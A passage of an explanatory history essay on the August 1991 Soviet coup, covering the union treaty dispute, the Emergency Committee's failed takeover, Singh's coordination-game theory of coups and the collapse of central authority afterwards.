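# The August 1991 Soviet coup and failed seizures of power that destroy the order they attack

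## The Soviet Union in the summer of 1991

In the August 1991 coup, eight senior Soviet officials, including the heads of the army, the interior ministry and the secret police, tried to take power from President Mikhail Gorbachev. They wanted to hold the country together and to stop a treaty that he was about to sign with the leaders of its republics. They announced on 19 August that they had taken over, but gave up within three days. By 26 December, the Soviet Union no longer existed.

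A coup is an illegal attempt by people inside the state to take control of its government, usually with or through the armed forces. The plotters normally want to replace the leader but keep the political order, the set of institutions and rules that govern the country, because they will need officials to obey them once they are in power. A political order depends on authority, which is the shared expectation that people will obey a given person's or body's orders. The expectation has to be shared because an official who receives a decree also considers whether his colleagues will carry it out, since ignoring it is dangerous if they do and obeying it may be dangerous if they don't. In the Soviet Union, that expectation had been weakening for about two years before the plotters sent tanks into Moscow.

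### The centre and the republics

The Soviet Union had two layers of government. Its fifteen republics, of which Russia was by far the largest, each had a parliament and a government. Above them was the centre, which consisted of the president, the all-Union ministries, the army, the KGB (the secret police and intelligence service) and the leadership of the Communist Party. The country was formally a federation, but according to the Los Angeles Times (1990), Moscow had long ruled the republics directly or through envoys with full powers. Gorbachev's aide Anatoly Chernyaev later acknowledged in the preface to the Gorbachev Foundation's *Союз можно было сохранить* ("The Union Could Have Been Preserved") that an over-centralised state had made Soviet federalism a fiction.

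The Party made this possible because its departments chose the people who staffed the state at every level, from the central ministries down to the districts. Its apparatus also ran through the army, the police and the economic bureaucracy. The political scientist Gordon Hahn describes this system in detail in *Perestroika's Demise*. Officials depended on the Party for their careers, and this tied the republics to Moscow more tightly than any law did. A republic's prime minister, for example, was formally subordinate to the Soviet government, but the Party had given him his job and could take it away.

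Little besides the Party joined the two layers. Gorbachev had led the Party since March 1985, and from 1988 he began moving power from its apparatus to elected state bodies, largely because the apparatus was obstructing his reforms. Hahn argues that this brought a rivalry latent in the structure into the open. Russia's leaders now had their own institutions, which they could use to claim the property and offices that Soviet officials ran in Russia.

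Elections sharpened the rivalry. In 1990 voters in the republics chose new parliaments, many of them in their first contested elections. The central Congress of People's Deputies dated from 1989, when the Party and other official organisations had filled a third of its seats without a popular vote. This Congress made Gorbachev president in March 1990. The historian Lewis Siegelbaum notes in *Nine Plus One Agreement* that Gorbachev resisted a general election for the post. Boris Yeltsin, a former Moscow Party chief whom Gorbachev had pushed out of the leadership, won a seat in Russia's new parliament, became its chairman, and then stood for the new Russian presidency. Russian voters elected him on 12 June 1991, giving him a popular mandate that Gorbachev lacked, and he took office on 10 July, according to Russian Life (2016).

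This was less true elsewhere. An essayist in The New York Review of Books (1991), writing that autumn, thought that only Yeltsin and the Baltic presidents had been tested in a struggle with the centre, and that few of the other leaders had a strong mandate. In Uzbekistan, Islam Karimov was a Party loyalist running a republic the Party controlled. But even he now had a parliament and a government that could pass laws in their own name, and he could use them whether or not his voters had had much choice.

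### Orders that nobody carried out

Russia's new parliament declared the republic sovereign on 12 June 1990. Uzbekistan's followed eight days later, and Ukraine's did so on 16 July by 355 votes to 4. Sovereignty usually fell short of independence, but it gave a republic's laws precedence on its own territory and started what people at the time called the war of laws. Russia's parliament restricted the application of Soviet statutes on finance and the economy and passed laws that contradicted them. Some republics stopped paying taxes to the centre. According to the same essay in The New York Review of Books, city councils with new anti-communist majorities then passed rules that conflicted with both Soviet and republican law, so a factory manager in Moscow might have three sets of instructions, each with legal backing. Chernyaev dates the worst of the damage to the Russian declaration, which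 he compares to pulling the central rod out of the Union.

Gorbachev responded by issuing dozens of decrees from early 1990, but the officials who were supposed to carry them out ignored most of them. Force also failed, because the central government used it on a small scale and then hesitated. In January 1991 Soviet troops attacked a television station in Vilnius, the Lithuanian capital, and left fourteen people dead. Gorbachev neither punished the commanders nor continued the crackdown, and Lithuania's elected government stayed in place.

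The economy kept getting worse. Shops lacked food and medicine, and some estimates put inflation above 300% a year. On 2 April the prime minister, Valentin Pavlov, ordered an increase in state prices. Coal miners had already been on strike for more than a month, and workers in several other industries now walked out too.

On 17 March 1991, Gorbachev held a referendum asking voters whether they considered it necessary to preserve the Soviet Union "as a renewed federation of equal sovereign republics". The authorities in six republics (Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Armenia, Georgia and Moldova) boycotted it. In the other nine, about 80% of the electorate turned out, and some 113 million people, just under 78% of those who cast valid votes, voted yes.

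Chernyaev treats this large majority as the people's clearly expressed will, which the republic leaders later trampled on. It's harder to say what the majority wanted, because the question offered union and sovereignty in the same phrase. A voter who liked the Soviet Union as it was and one who wanted a loose league of states could both honestly vote yes. In Ukraine 71% did, but on the same day 82% approved a second question that made membership conditional on Ukraine's own declaration of sovereignty. Moscow split almost exactly in half, and the yes vote was under 45% in Kyiv and a reported 98% in Turkmenistan. Russia's ballot also included a question on whether to create an elected Russian presidency, which Yeltsin won three months later.

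### The New Union Treaty

On 23 April Gorbachev met the leaders of nine republics at Novo-Ogaryovo, a government estate outside Moscow, to negotiate a replacement for the 1922 treaty that had founded the Soviet Union. The six boycotting republics declined to come. Gorbachev had relied on the conservatives in his government since the previous autumn, and Siegelbaum reads the meeting as the point when he dropped them. The negotiations ended on 23 July after a twelve-hour session, and the Los Angeles Times' *New Soviet Federal Treaty Completed* (1991) reported the outcome as a triumph for him. Vladimir Isakov (1998) reconstructed the session's discussion in *Расчлененка. Кто и как развалил Советский Союз* ("Dismembered: Who Broke Up the Soviet Union, and How"). Gorbachev complained that people were already attacking the draft for breaking up the country. He thought it allowed as much freedom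 as possible and that going any further would lead to disintegration. Pavlov and the defence minister, Dmitry Yazov, were present, and four weeks later both were members of the Emergency Committee.

*Pravda*, the Party newspaper, printed the final text of the new union treaty on 15 August, and the Gorbachev Foundation's *Договор о Союзе Суверенных Государств* ("Treaty on the Union of Sovereign States") reproduces it. The country would have become the Union of Soviet Sovereign Republics, which dropped the word "Socialist" but kept the same initials. Membership was voluntary and members could leave. Under Article 5 the centre kept command of the armed forces, state security, diplomacy, the issue of money and nuclear power. But Article 6 required it to agree with the republics on the policies behind most of these, including military policy, foreign policy, security strategy, and taxes and prices.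 Any power that neither article listed belonged to the republics.

The draft Union Treaty also gave the republics ownership of the land, minerals and water. Yeltsin had wanted only the republics to levy taxes, but Article 9 provided for federal taxes as well. The centre had to agree fixed rates for these with the republics, based on an itemised list of spending, and the republics would supervise how it spent the money.

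The Union treaty offered a compromise in the war of laws between the Union and the republics. Under Article 11, Union law would prevail on subjects the treaty assigned to the Union, and republic law would prevail on everything else. Each side could suspend the other's laws until a constitutional court ruled, within a month, so the arrangement might have led to many court cases. These terms were more balanced than the treaty's reputation suggests, and narrower than Siegelbaum's summary that it gave republic laws supremacy over Union legislation.

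Some of the treaty's clauses directly affected the men who ran the central government. Article 4 barred the use of Defence Ministry troops inside the country except for disasters, urgent economic work and lawful states of emergency. Voters would elect the Union's president, who would need a majority both across the Union and in most of its member states. The president would then form a new cabinet with the consent of a chamber of republic delegates, and the republics' prime ministers would have a vote in the cabinet. Existing bodies would keep their powers until the new ones formed, so the men in office would lose their posts some months after the signing.

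The signing was to begin in Moscow on 20 August, with the republics signing in stages.

| Position in mid-August 1991 | Republics |
|---|---|
| Due to sign on 20 August | Russia, Kazakhstan, Uzbekistan |
| Had agreed to sign, at later dates | Azerbaijan, Byelorussia (now Belarus), Kirghizia (now Kyrgyzstan), Tajikistan, Turkmenistan |
| Undecided | Ukraine |
| Not signing | Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Armenia, Georgia, Moldova |

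Eight of the fifteen republics were expected to sign the new Union treaty, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Step Back for Reforms* (1991), published during the coup. The most serious absence was Ukraine, which had more than 50 million people. Its leaders said they favoured the treaty, but its parliament had put off discussing it until the autumn. Grigory Revenko, Gorbachev's adviser on the treaty and himself Ukrainian, told reporters in July that this delay kept him from celebrating. For republics that stayed out, Article 23 of the treaty provided only that Soviet legislation and mutual agreements would settle their relations with the new Union.

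Russia's commitment to the treaty was less secure than the table suggests. Isakov, a member of its parliament, maintains that the deputies would have refused to ratify the text, and that Yeltsin scheduled the signing during their recess so that it would be done before they could object. The recess is documented, but Isakov was a bitter opponent of Yeltsin, so his account of the motive deserves some suspicion. Historians still dispute whether a union on these terms could have lasted.

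### The Emergency Committee

The eight officials who tried to stop the signing took the name State Committee on the State of Emergency, GKChP in its Russian initials.

| Member | Office in August 1991 |
|---|---|
| Gennady Yanayev | Vice-president of the Soviet Union |
| Valentin Pavlov | Prime minister |
| Vladimir Kryuchkov | Chairman of the KGB |
| Dmitry Yazov | Minister of defence |
| Boris Pugo | Minister of the interior |
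| Oleg Baklanov | First deputy chairman of the Defence Council, which oversaw the military and its industries |
| Vasily Starodubtsev | Chairman of the Peasants' Union, a lobby of collective-farm managers |
| Alexander Tizyakov | President of an association of state enterprises |

Yanayev was the Committee's nominal head, but the National Security Archive (2011), a Washington research institute that publishes declassified documents, names Kryuchkov and Yazov as the real leaders. Several others took part without joining the Committee, including Gorbachev's chief of staff, Valery Boldin, and the commander of the ground forces, Valentin Varennikov.

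Gorbachev had appointed most of these men to their posts. *A Lesson in Ineptitude* (Foye, 1991), an analysis for the American-funded broadcaster Radio Liberty, appeared days after the coup failed. It traced the plot to the winter of 1990–91, when Gorbachev allied himself with the hardliners and presided over a joint security apparatus of KGB, interior ministry and airborne troops. In the spring he sided with the reformers again but left that apparatus and its leaders in place.

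The hardliners' grievances were old by then. They had watched Eastern Europe leave the Soviet bloc and the Baltic republics try to leave the Soviet Union. As early as December 1990, Kryuchkov had asked two KGB officers to prepare measures for a state of emergency. In June 1991 Pavlov asked the Soviet parliament for extraordinary powers without clearing it with Gorbachev, and Yazov, Kryuchkov and Pugo condemned perestroika, Gorbachev's reform programme, in a closed session (Radio Liberty, 1991). Gorbachev got parliament to reject the request but dismissed nobody. In July Yeltsin banned Party cells from workplaces in Russia, and Foye thinks the hardliners feared that they would be banned from the army next.

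All of this explains why a coup came at some point in 1991. There are two compatible explanations for why it came in August. The first is the treaty, which was due to be signed on the 20th. The National Security Archive (2021) calls the signing date "a key precipitator", and the sequence of events supports this. *Pravda* printed the text on 15 August, and the plotters met at a KGB guesthouse on the 17th to review it. There they decided to declare a state of emergency from the 19th. After the 20th they would have been attacking an agreement already in force in Russia.

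The other possible explanation is that they wanted to keep their jobs. On 29 July Gorbachev, Yeltsin and the Kazakh president, Nursultan Nazarbayev, met at Novo-Ogaryovo to discuss who would govern once the treaty was signed, and the KGB secretly recorded them. Gorbachev, who dated the meeting a day later, told RFE/RL (1996), Radio Liberty's parent organisation, that the three had agreed that Yazov and Kryuchkov would retire on grounds of age. He also said he had backed Nazarbayev to replace Pavlov. Other accounts add Pugo to the list of those to be removed. According to Gorbachev, Kryuchkov used the recording to win over army commanders, but Gorbachev was speaking five years after the event and had heard this from a general he did not name. The recording can't have prompted the plan, which the KGB had begun eight months before, and the changes discussed threatened at most four of the eight.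 But the most powerful of them probably learned from it that if they waited, they would lose the offices they needed in order to act. On 4 August Gorbachev left for a holiday in Crimea, intending to be back for the signing.

Gorbachev and the Committee both wanted to keep a single country with its capital in Moscow, but they disagreed about the treaty, which he thought would save the country and they thought would end it. The Committee moved against Gorbachev and the treaty to restore the state to what it had been, but the state collapsed instead. Every step of the plan had relied on that state. Yazov could order tanks into Moscow only because tank commanders still expected one another to obey the minister of defence. The coup would test that expectation in a country where officials had learned over more than a year that they could ignore the president's decrees and keep their jobs.

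## 18 to 21 August 1991: how the seizure was attempted and why it failed

The Emergency Committee's plan relied on Gorbachev's cooperation. Its members expected him to declare a state of emergency, or at least to let Vice-President Yanayev do so in his place until the Soviet parliament met on 26 August. When he refused, they had to improvise, as the historian Amy Knight argued in The New York Review of Books in 2012.

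### Sunday 18 August: the visit to Foros

Late on Sunday afternoon a delegation that included Baklanov and General Varennikov arrived unannounced at Gorbachev's holiday villa at Foros, on the Crimean coast. KGB officers had just cut his telephone lines. According to Gorbachev, the visitors presented their plan, he rejected it angrily, and they kept him hostage for three days.

Witnesses contradict each other about what Gorbachev told his visitors. According to Savranskaya (2011), in *The August 1991 Coup in Moscow, 20 Years Later*, the diary of his aide Chernyaev, who was at the villa, supports Gorbachev's claim that he refused to cooperate and demanded to go back to Moscow and face parliament. Sebestyen (2026), in *The botched coup that presaged the end of the Soviet Union*, a review of a new history by Robert Service, gives the reply as "Go to hell, shitfaces." Baklanov, who was in the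 room, remembered Gorbachev approving. In the Los Angeles Times' *Coup Leaders to Testify Gorbachev OKd Plot* (1993), he quoted Gorbachev as saying, "Go ahead, take measures." Yanayev, who had stayed in Moscow, told the same newspaper that Gorbachev was waiting to see who won.

Baklanov was about to stand trial for treason, so he had reason to remember it that way. But Knight found support for parts of the plotters' story. In a transcript of a cabinet meeting on 3 August, which Varennikov printed in his memoirs, Gorbachev told ministers that "emergency measures are needed" and that he was going on holiday so as not to interfere with their work. In 1994 a Russian military court acquitted Varennikov, who had turned down an amnesty to stand trial. The senior prosecutor concluded that Gorbachev had at least limited use of a telephone and could have flown to Moscow. In a reply to critics in The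 New York Review of Books, Knight also pointed out that the industrialist Arkady Volsky claimed Gorbachev had called him well after the lines went dead. A letter-writer in the same magazine objected that the plotters' own evidence showed Gorbachev had told them to leave, which an accomplice had no reason to do.

The plotters' behaviour that night suggests that Gorbachev did refuse. They would hardly have needed to invent an illness if he had told them to go ahead, and Knight herself writes that his refusal threw them into a panic. It's much less clear how closely the KGB confined him, or how much he had encouraged his ministers beforehand. If he had hinted for months that he might accept emergency rule, that would explain why they had no serious plan for a refusal.

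The delegation was back in the Kremlin by about ten in the evening. Only Yanayev, who had learned of the plot a few hours earlier, could give the takeover a legal appearance. He protested that there was no evidence Gorbachev was ill and said he didn't feel ready to be president. His colleagues pressed him, and he signed a decree taking over the president's powers on the grounds that Gorbachev was ill.

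### Monday 19 August: tanks, Yeltsin and television

The Committee moved to control the broadcasters before it announced anything. *Televorot* (Bonnell and Freidin, 1993), a study of the coup on television, describes officials telephoning news editors from one in the morning and paratroopers surrounding the television centre at dawn. State radio announced the state of emergency at about six, and television filled most of the day with *Swan Lake*. The Committee allowed only nine newspapers to keep publishing. Yazov put the army on alert and cancelled leave at 4.30 a.m., according to a coded directive that a Moscow newspaper later printed and *Leading Plotters in the Armed Forces* (Foye, 1991) summarised. Tanks from two divisions stationed near Moscow then drove into the city.

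Yeltsin was at his country house in a government compound outside Moscow, with his name at the top of a list of people for the KGB to arrest. Sebestyen puts the list at 50 names and says that the plotters caught none of them. Accounts of how Yeltsin escaped don't agree:

- The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that a KGB squad narrowly missed him at several places.
- Lepingwell (1992), in *Soviet Civil-Military Relations and the August Coup*, cites Russian press reports that the KGB's Alpha commandos disregarded their orders.
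- In a third version, Kryuchkov cancelled the operation because he feared a backlash and still hoped that Yeltsin would side with the Committee against Gorbachev.
- The military court found no evidence that anyone had ordered the arrest of members of the Russian government.

The memoir of Andrei Kozyrev, Russia's foreign minister, is evidence against the idea that Yeltsin narrowly escaped capture. In *The Firebird*, Kozyrev (2019) recalls driving into the compound that morning past armoured vehicles, soldiers with machine guns and men he took for KGB officers. They let his car through, so the armed men near Yeltsin's house seem to have had no orders to stop anyone.

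Yeltsin drove to the White House, which housed Russia's parliament and government. Shortly before one o'clock he climbed onto an armoured vehicle outside and denounced the Committee. Most accounts call the vehicle a tank (a disabled one, according to Siegelbaum's *The August Coup*), but Savranskaya identifies it as an armoured personnel carrier. He issued a decree declaring the Committee unconstitutional, its orders void and its members liable to prosecution, and he appealed directly to soldiers and KGB officers.

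Yeltsin was less certain than he looked. Vadim Bakatin, a former Soviet interior minister who was with him that morning, recalled in Time's *Postmortem Anatomy of A Coup* that Yeltsin at first didn't want to claim command of the troops on Russian soil because he feared splitting the army and starting a civil war. Bakatin and others argued that the army might eventually obey the Committee if nobody with constitutional authority countermanded its orders. Alexander Rutskoi and Ruslan Khasbulatov, then Yeltsin's allies, later claimed that he had considered fleeing to the Americans. The Moscow Times' *How I Remember the Putsch* (2018) reported their claim, but it deserves little weight because both men had turned against him by 1993.

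At six in the evening Yanayev and four colleagues held a press conference. Yazov and Kryuchkov, the two members who commanded the most armed men, stayed away. Tatyana Malkina, a 24-year-old reporter from a newspaper the Committee had just banned, asked Yanayev whether he understood that he had carried out a coup, and whether he preferred the comparison with 1917 or 1964, the year Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues removed him from power. Yanayev's voice trembled and his hands shook. Bonnell and Freidin think the men on the platform may not have realised they were on live television.

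*Vremya*, the main evening news, aired at nine and typically drew about 150 million viewers, more than 80% of Soviet adults. That night it included a report by Sergei Medvedev with a clip of Yeltsin on the tank. Although the Committee controlled the channel, its broadcast showed viewers across the country, on the first evening of the takeover, that the president of Russia was free and opposed it.

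Outside Moscow, many officials avoided taking sides. Varennikov went to Kyiv with a group of generals to demand a state of emergency, but Leonid Kravchuk, the chairman of Ukraine's parliament, stalled him with questions about procedure. Leningrad's military commander announced a state of emergency on local television, then halted his troops outside the city under pressure from the mayor. By early on 21 August he was neutral. Only about 30% of local governments in Russia declared support for Yeltsin, according to a Radio Liberty report that Lepingwell cites.

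### 20 and 21 August: the assault that never came

At ten on Monday night a battalion of paratroopers under General Alexander Lebed reached the White House with up to twenty light armoured vehicles. The Moscow Times' *Moscow in 1991, Grozny in 1995* reported that he had orders to "secure" the building, without making clear against whom. One of the officers organising the defence had seen him with members of Alpha and believed he had come to attack.

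At midday on 20 August a deputy defence minister, Vladislav Achalov, met the airborne commander Pavel Grachev, the deputy interior minister Boris Gromov and senior KGB officers to plan an attack. Paratroopers would clear corridors through the crowd and storm the entrances, and Alpha would then sweep the building room by room. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Russian Military's Role in Politics* (1995), an American military study, reconstructs the meeting from the participants' testimony. Nobody refused his task. Grachev thought the operation a "dubious idea" but testified that "I kept my opinion to myself." Privately, he and the air force commander, Yevgeny Shaposhnikov, were promising Yeltsin's side that they would defy an order to attack.

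That night tens of thousands of people stood around the White House behind barricades. Soon after midnight three young men died in a nearby street while trying to block armoured vehicles. Knight writes that the deaths were later found to be accidental. When Achalov reported on the size of the crowd, Yazov told the troops to halt.

On the morning of 21 August Yazov met the ministry's senior commanders, who decided to withdraw the troops from Moscow. He had already told Kryuchkov that he was "withdrawing from these games". Another deputy minister, Yuri Yashin, said afterwards that the commanders had urged Yazov to leave the Committee, and that the withdrawal order went out before it was clear the coup would fail. Foye noted that Yashin was plainly trying to deflect blame from the army. Kryuchkov and Yazov flew to Foros to make a last appeal to Gorbachev. Gorbachev flew back to Moscow that night,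 and by 22 August the leading plotters were under arrest, except for Pugo, who killed himself.

It's still unclear whether anyone disobeyed an order to storm the White House. Time reported one version in which Lebed's virtual defection wrecked the plan, and another in which Shaposhnikov and Grachev refused to attack. *Gorbachev, Perestroika, and the Collapse of the Soviet Union, 1985–1991* (Taylor, 2010) also attributes the coup's collapse to key subordinates who refused to follow orders. But the military court found no evidence that the heads of the army, KGB or interior ministry had given an order to seize the building. The Institute for National Strategic Studies also says that Yazov halted the operation before anyone had to decide whether to obey.

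After the coup, officers had good reasons to say that they had refused to carry out the plan. Grachev had attended planning sessions with the KGB on 5 and 16 August, and Shaposhnikov became defence minister within days of the coup's failure. Most likely, the plan existed, several commanders had decided not to carry it out, and the final order never came.

### Coups as coordination games

Judged by weapons alone, the Committee should have won easily, since its members headed the army, the KGB and the police. Their generals carried out the order to occupy Moscow and voiced no objection to the plan for an assault. Very few units defected to Yeltsin, although his side announced one defection after another. In the best-known case, Rutskoi persuaded a tank major to change sides, and six of the major's ten tanks moved to the White House.

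The political scientist Naunihal Singh addresses this puzzle in the last case study of his book *Seizing Power*, first published in 2014. He chose 1991 as a hard case because his statistics suggest that coups by senior officers succeed more often than coups by junior ones, and no coup could have had more senior leaders. Singh rejects the older views that a coup is a battle, won by the stronger or more skilful side, or a kind of election, won by the side with more support among officers and politicians. Orbach (2017) gives a full account of Singh's argument in *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups*.

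Singh thinks a coup is a coordination game, which he defines as a situation in which "each individual has an incentive to do what others are doing" (quoted by the political science site Good Authority). An officer who backs the losing side may go to prison or be shot, and officers on both sides want to avoid a civil war inside their own army. So each officer tries to work out which side the rest will support, and joins it even if he dislikes it.

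The evidence comes from a database of coup attempts around the world between 1950 and 2000, and from hundreds of hours of interviews about seven attempts in Ghana. Most of the officers Singh interviewed told him that their political beliefs had little to do with which side they chose. They had looked for the likely winner, partly to protect themselves and partly to avoid sacrificing their soldiers to a lost cause. This helps explain why most coups involve little bloodshed, since the weaker side usually gives up once it's clear which side the army will back.

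On this theory, plotters should use their broadcast to announce that they have already won and that resistance is minor, rather than to air their grievances. If enough officers believe this, it becomes true. Singh told On the Media's *Breaking News Consumer's Handbook* in July 2016 that a coup "has to appear to be inevitable".

A mass broadcast is useful because it creates common knowledge, which means that everyone knows a fact, everyone knows that the others know it, and so on. Singh takes the idea from another political scientist, Michael Chwe. An officer who sees on the main television channel that the plotters are nervous learns more than he would from a rumour, because he also learns that his colleagues have seen it and can assume he has too.

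A made-up example shows how much can depend on this. Suppose an officer values the possible outcomes as follows.

| | Coup wins | Coup loses |
|---|---|---|
| He joins | +1 | −4 |
| He stays out | −1 | +1 |

Let *p* be the chance he gives the coup of winning. Joining is worth *p* − 4(1 − *p*), or 5*p* − 4. Staying out is worth (1 − *p*) − *p*, or 1 − 2*p*. He does better by joining only if 5*p* − 4 is greater than 1 − 2*p*, so *p* must exceed 5/7, or about 71%.

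An officer who puts the coup's chances at 80% joins, because joining is worth 0 and staying out −0.6. If a bad broadcast cuts his estimate to 60%, joining is worth −1 and staying out −0.2, so he stays out. If every officer has the same payoffs and watches the same broadcast, they all switch at once, even though none of them has changed his mind about whether the coup is a good idea. The coup needs those officers to win, so its real chances fall too, and the lower estimate turns out to be right.

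### How well this fits August 1991

In Singh's account, as Orbach summarises it, Yeltsin's side won a contest over expectations by convincing the public and the army that the plotters were decrepit old men without support, and that soldiers were deserting them in large numbers. This was largely misinformation, but the plotters came to believe it too. They were almost certain that their troops would disobey, so they cancelled the attack.

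The Committee spent much of its first morning justifying itself. Its opening statements included a decree claiming that the president was ill, an appeal to the Soviet people and a critique of the union treaty. The press conference then made the Committee's weakness common knowledge.

The generals' behaviour fits too. Shaposhnikov said in an interview a week later that when Yazov first briefed the commanders, he felt he couldn't safely share his unease with anyone in the room. He sounded out some colleagues and concluded that allies would be hard to find. By the morning of 21 August, he and the heads of the navy and the strategic rocket forces were openly calling for the troops to leave Moscow. Some had probably had doubts from the start, but by then they could voice them in front of one another.

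No single piece of evidence shows officers changing sides because of what they saw on television, and there are other explanations for why they held back. Brian Martin, a scholar of nonviolent action, gives most of the credit to popular resistance. He argues that journalists and historians dismissed the plotters as incompetent because they underrated the people who refused to cooperate with the coup. Printers at the newspaper *Izvestia* wouldn't print an issue unless it carried Yeltsin's declaration. A *Pravda* journalist slipped news of Yeltsin's call for a general strike into his question at the press conference. People in the streets climbed onto tanks to argue with the conscripts inside, many of whom were 18 or 19.

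Martin concedes that only a tiny fraction of the population did anything, even in Moscow, and that the general strike never took place, so a national uprising did not make the country ungovernable. But the crowd at the White House mattered a great deal. The Institute for National Strategic Studies concludes that the crowd's size, and the prospect of mass bloodshed, deterred Yazov far more than any defections did. Singh holds that civilians matter in a coup only if they can influence officers. These civilians evidently could, so he and Martin disagree less about 1991 than they seem to.

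Lepingwell argues that threats to the army's autonomy and to the country's unity drew the army's leaders into the coup, while military professionalism was a barrier to intervention and paralysed the army once the coup had begun. This explains the mixture of obedience and inaction better than a story of heroic refusal does. But professional officers also obey the minister of defence, and these officers did so until the night of 20 August, so professionalism alone doesn't explain why they stopped then.

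Self-protection may explain more of the commanders' reluctance. They had learned from earlier crackdowns that politicians would give orders by telephone and then deny them. The Moscow Times' *The Military's Role in Defeating the Coup* (2011) quotes an officer who said that since 1988 he had never received a written order to deploy troops against civilians. In August the plotters also refused to put orders in writing, and commanders suspected that the army would again take the blame for any deaths.

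The army was also divided. The commander of the Far Eastern district said afterwards that half the army had backed the coup, though he later seemed to retreat from this. Such divisions fit easily into Singh's theory, because an officer who knows the army is split will find it harder to guess which way it will go. The political scientist David Mendeloff made a related argument using surveys of Russian officers. According to a summary in MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes, he found that declining discipline and organisation led the military to underestimate its own capacity to carry out a coup.

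The strongest rival to Singh's explanation is that commanders were willing to deploy troops but unwilling to shed blood, which the Institute for National Strategic Studies thinks doomed the coup. To compare the two explanations, suppose the officer in the example loses 8 points if he takes part in an attack on a crowd and the coup fails, instead of the 4 he would lose for merely joining a failed coup. Joining is now worth 9*p* − 8, so he needs the coup's chance of success to be more than 9/11, or about 82%. An officer who puts that chance at 80% would therefore drive his tanks into Moscow on Monday and refuse to storm the parliament on Tuesday, even though his estimate had not changed.

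The refusal to attack doesn't by itself show that the plotters had lost the contest over expectations. A general might have thought they were still likely to win but decided that the consequences of being wrong had become too serious. And an officer who wouldn't fire on civilians whatever the odds isn't acting on expectations about who will win, as Singh's theory assumes. Shaposhnikov may have been one, since he later claimed to have been planning an air attack on the Kremlin if the order to storm came, which would be strange for an officer who was waiting to see who would win. The fear of bloodshed probably explains Yazov's decision to halt better than the press conference does. Singh's theory is more useful for explaining why Yazov's generals were already preparing to disobey him, and why the attempt collapsed within hours of that decision when the Committee still had nearly all its troops.

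### When plotters hold the broadcasters and still lose

The main objection to Singh is that controlling the broadcasters often isn't enough. In July 2016, soldiers trying to overthrow Turkey's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, failed even though they seized the state broadcaster and CNN Türk, a private news channel. The political scientist Beth Rabinowitz raises this case in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*. Orbach adds that Erdoğan reached the country through an aide's iPhone and that angry crowds surrounded the rebels' tanks. He thinks Singh's emphasis on a single broadcast is a little dated and that Singh should reconsider his view of street protest.

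Singh replies that the quality of the message matters as well as control of the broadcast. The Turkish plotters failed to shut down CNN Türk before Erdoğan used it, and they had a newsreader deliver an anonymous statement, which Singh told On the Media "lacked credibility". A general who shows his own face is staking his life on the outcome, so viewers infer that he expects to win. By this standard the Soviet Committee did badly, since its most powerful members weren't on the platform and the hands of the man who was there shook.

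This reply risks being circular. Anyone can call a message poor once the coup has failed, so the theory needs a judgement made before the result was known. There is at least one for 1991. The British ambassador, Rodric Braithwaite, described the plotters' indecisiveness in a telegram dated 20 August, which Savranskaya published. But Martin notes that the CIA had advised President George H. W. Bush that the coup was likely to succeed, so the signs weren't obvious to everyone.

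Rabinowitz's further objection is harder to answer. Plotters may fail to send a convincing message because the government they're attacking has too much support, in which case that support is the underlying reason they fail. Orbach's study of the July 1944 plot against Hitler suggests the same. The conspirators kept assuring other officers that the whole army was with them, but nobody believed them once they knew Hitler was alive.

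The Soviet plotters had a similar problem. Gorbachev was unpopular, but he was alive, and there was no evidence for their claim that he was too ill to govern. Yeltsin had won an election two months earlier and was telling soldiers that the Committee's orders were illegal. A calmer man than Yanayev might have kept more officers unsure for longer, but he would still have had to rely on the same claim about Gorbachev's health.

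## 22 August to early September 1991: how the central institutions lost their authority

Gorbachev returned to office after the coup failed, but he lacked the means to govern. He had governed through the Party, the KGB, the army and a cabinet of ministers, and leading figures in all four had just tried to overthrow him or stood by while others did. He landed in Moscow early on 22 August and began filling the empty posts himself, making Mikhail Moiseyev, chief of the General Staff, acting defence minister. The same day *Izvestia* quoted an officer who said that Moiseyev had sent out coded plans for seizing cities. About 24 hours later, according to Foye, Moiseyev had lost all his commands. The KGB meanwhile went through what Time's *The Shakeout* called a "bewildering two-day shuffle of leaders".

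The appointments that lasted date from 23 August, when Gorbachev and Yeltsin talked alone for an hour and a half. Shaposhnikov, who had promised Yeltsin's side that he would defy an order to attack, became defence minister. Bakatin, who had been with Yeltsin on the first morning of the coup, took over the KGB. The new Soviet interior minister, Viktor Barannikov, came straight from the same job in Yeltsin's government. Gorbachev also announced that if either he or Yeltsin was unable to give orders, the other would automatically take over his powers, so the president of one republic could now take over the powers of the Union president.

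### Yeltsin's decrees and the session of 23 August

Yeltsin had claimed command of the Union's bodies in Russia on the first day of the coup. *Eltsin Voids the Acts of the Putsch* (1991) reproduces his Decree No. 61 of 19 August from an email that a Moscow computer user sent that evening. Yeltsin argued that the men who ran the Union's government had formed an unconstitutional body, leaving the country without a functioning lawful executive. He therefore placed every Union executive body on Russian soil under his authority as president of Russia until an emergency session of the Congress of People's Deputies met. Russia's own KGB, interior ministry and defence committee would do the work of their Union counterparts.

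Other decrees followed while the tanks were still in Moscow. On 20 August Yeltsin declared that property on Russian territory belonged to Russia, except for what the republic had delegated to the Union. On 21 August he put Soviet central television under his own government and dismissed its head. The state news agency, TASS, said that decree would stand only until Gorbachev ruled on it, according to RFE/RL's *Daily Report No. 159* (1991).

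Gorbachev went to the White House on 23 August to thank the Russian parliament. Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Eltsin Humiliates Gorbachev* (1991) reproduces the TASS record of the visit. Gorbachev praised Yeltsin's "outstanding role", then tried to name the Soviet ministers who had refused to go along with the Committee, and had to apologise when the deputies objected to one name. Yeltsin told him to read aloud the notes of a cabinet meeting from the evening of 19 August. Gorbachev, who hadn't yet looked at them, read a hostile audience the evidence that many of his own ministers had supported the men holding him in Crimea.

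Gorbachev then conceded the legality of Yeltsin's decrees, saying that they had suited the circumstances and were "perfectly legitimate". Yeltsin asked him to confirm this by a decree of his own. Gorbachev protested that they "have not agreed to give away everything right away", but a moment later he promised the decree and called it "a necessary precedent". Yeltsin handed him a folder containing everything he had signed during the siege, but pointed out only later in the session that it included the decree on property. Gorbachev replied that he didn't think he had walked into a trap, though the wording should be more precise.

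Gorbachev's promise mattered more than any single item in the folder. For a year and a half he had insisted that republics could not override the Union by passing their own laws. He had now accepted that a republic's president could take over Union bodies by decree and have the Union's president confirm it afterwards.

### The Party

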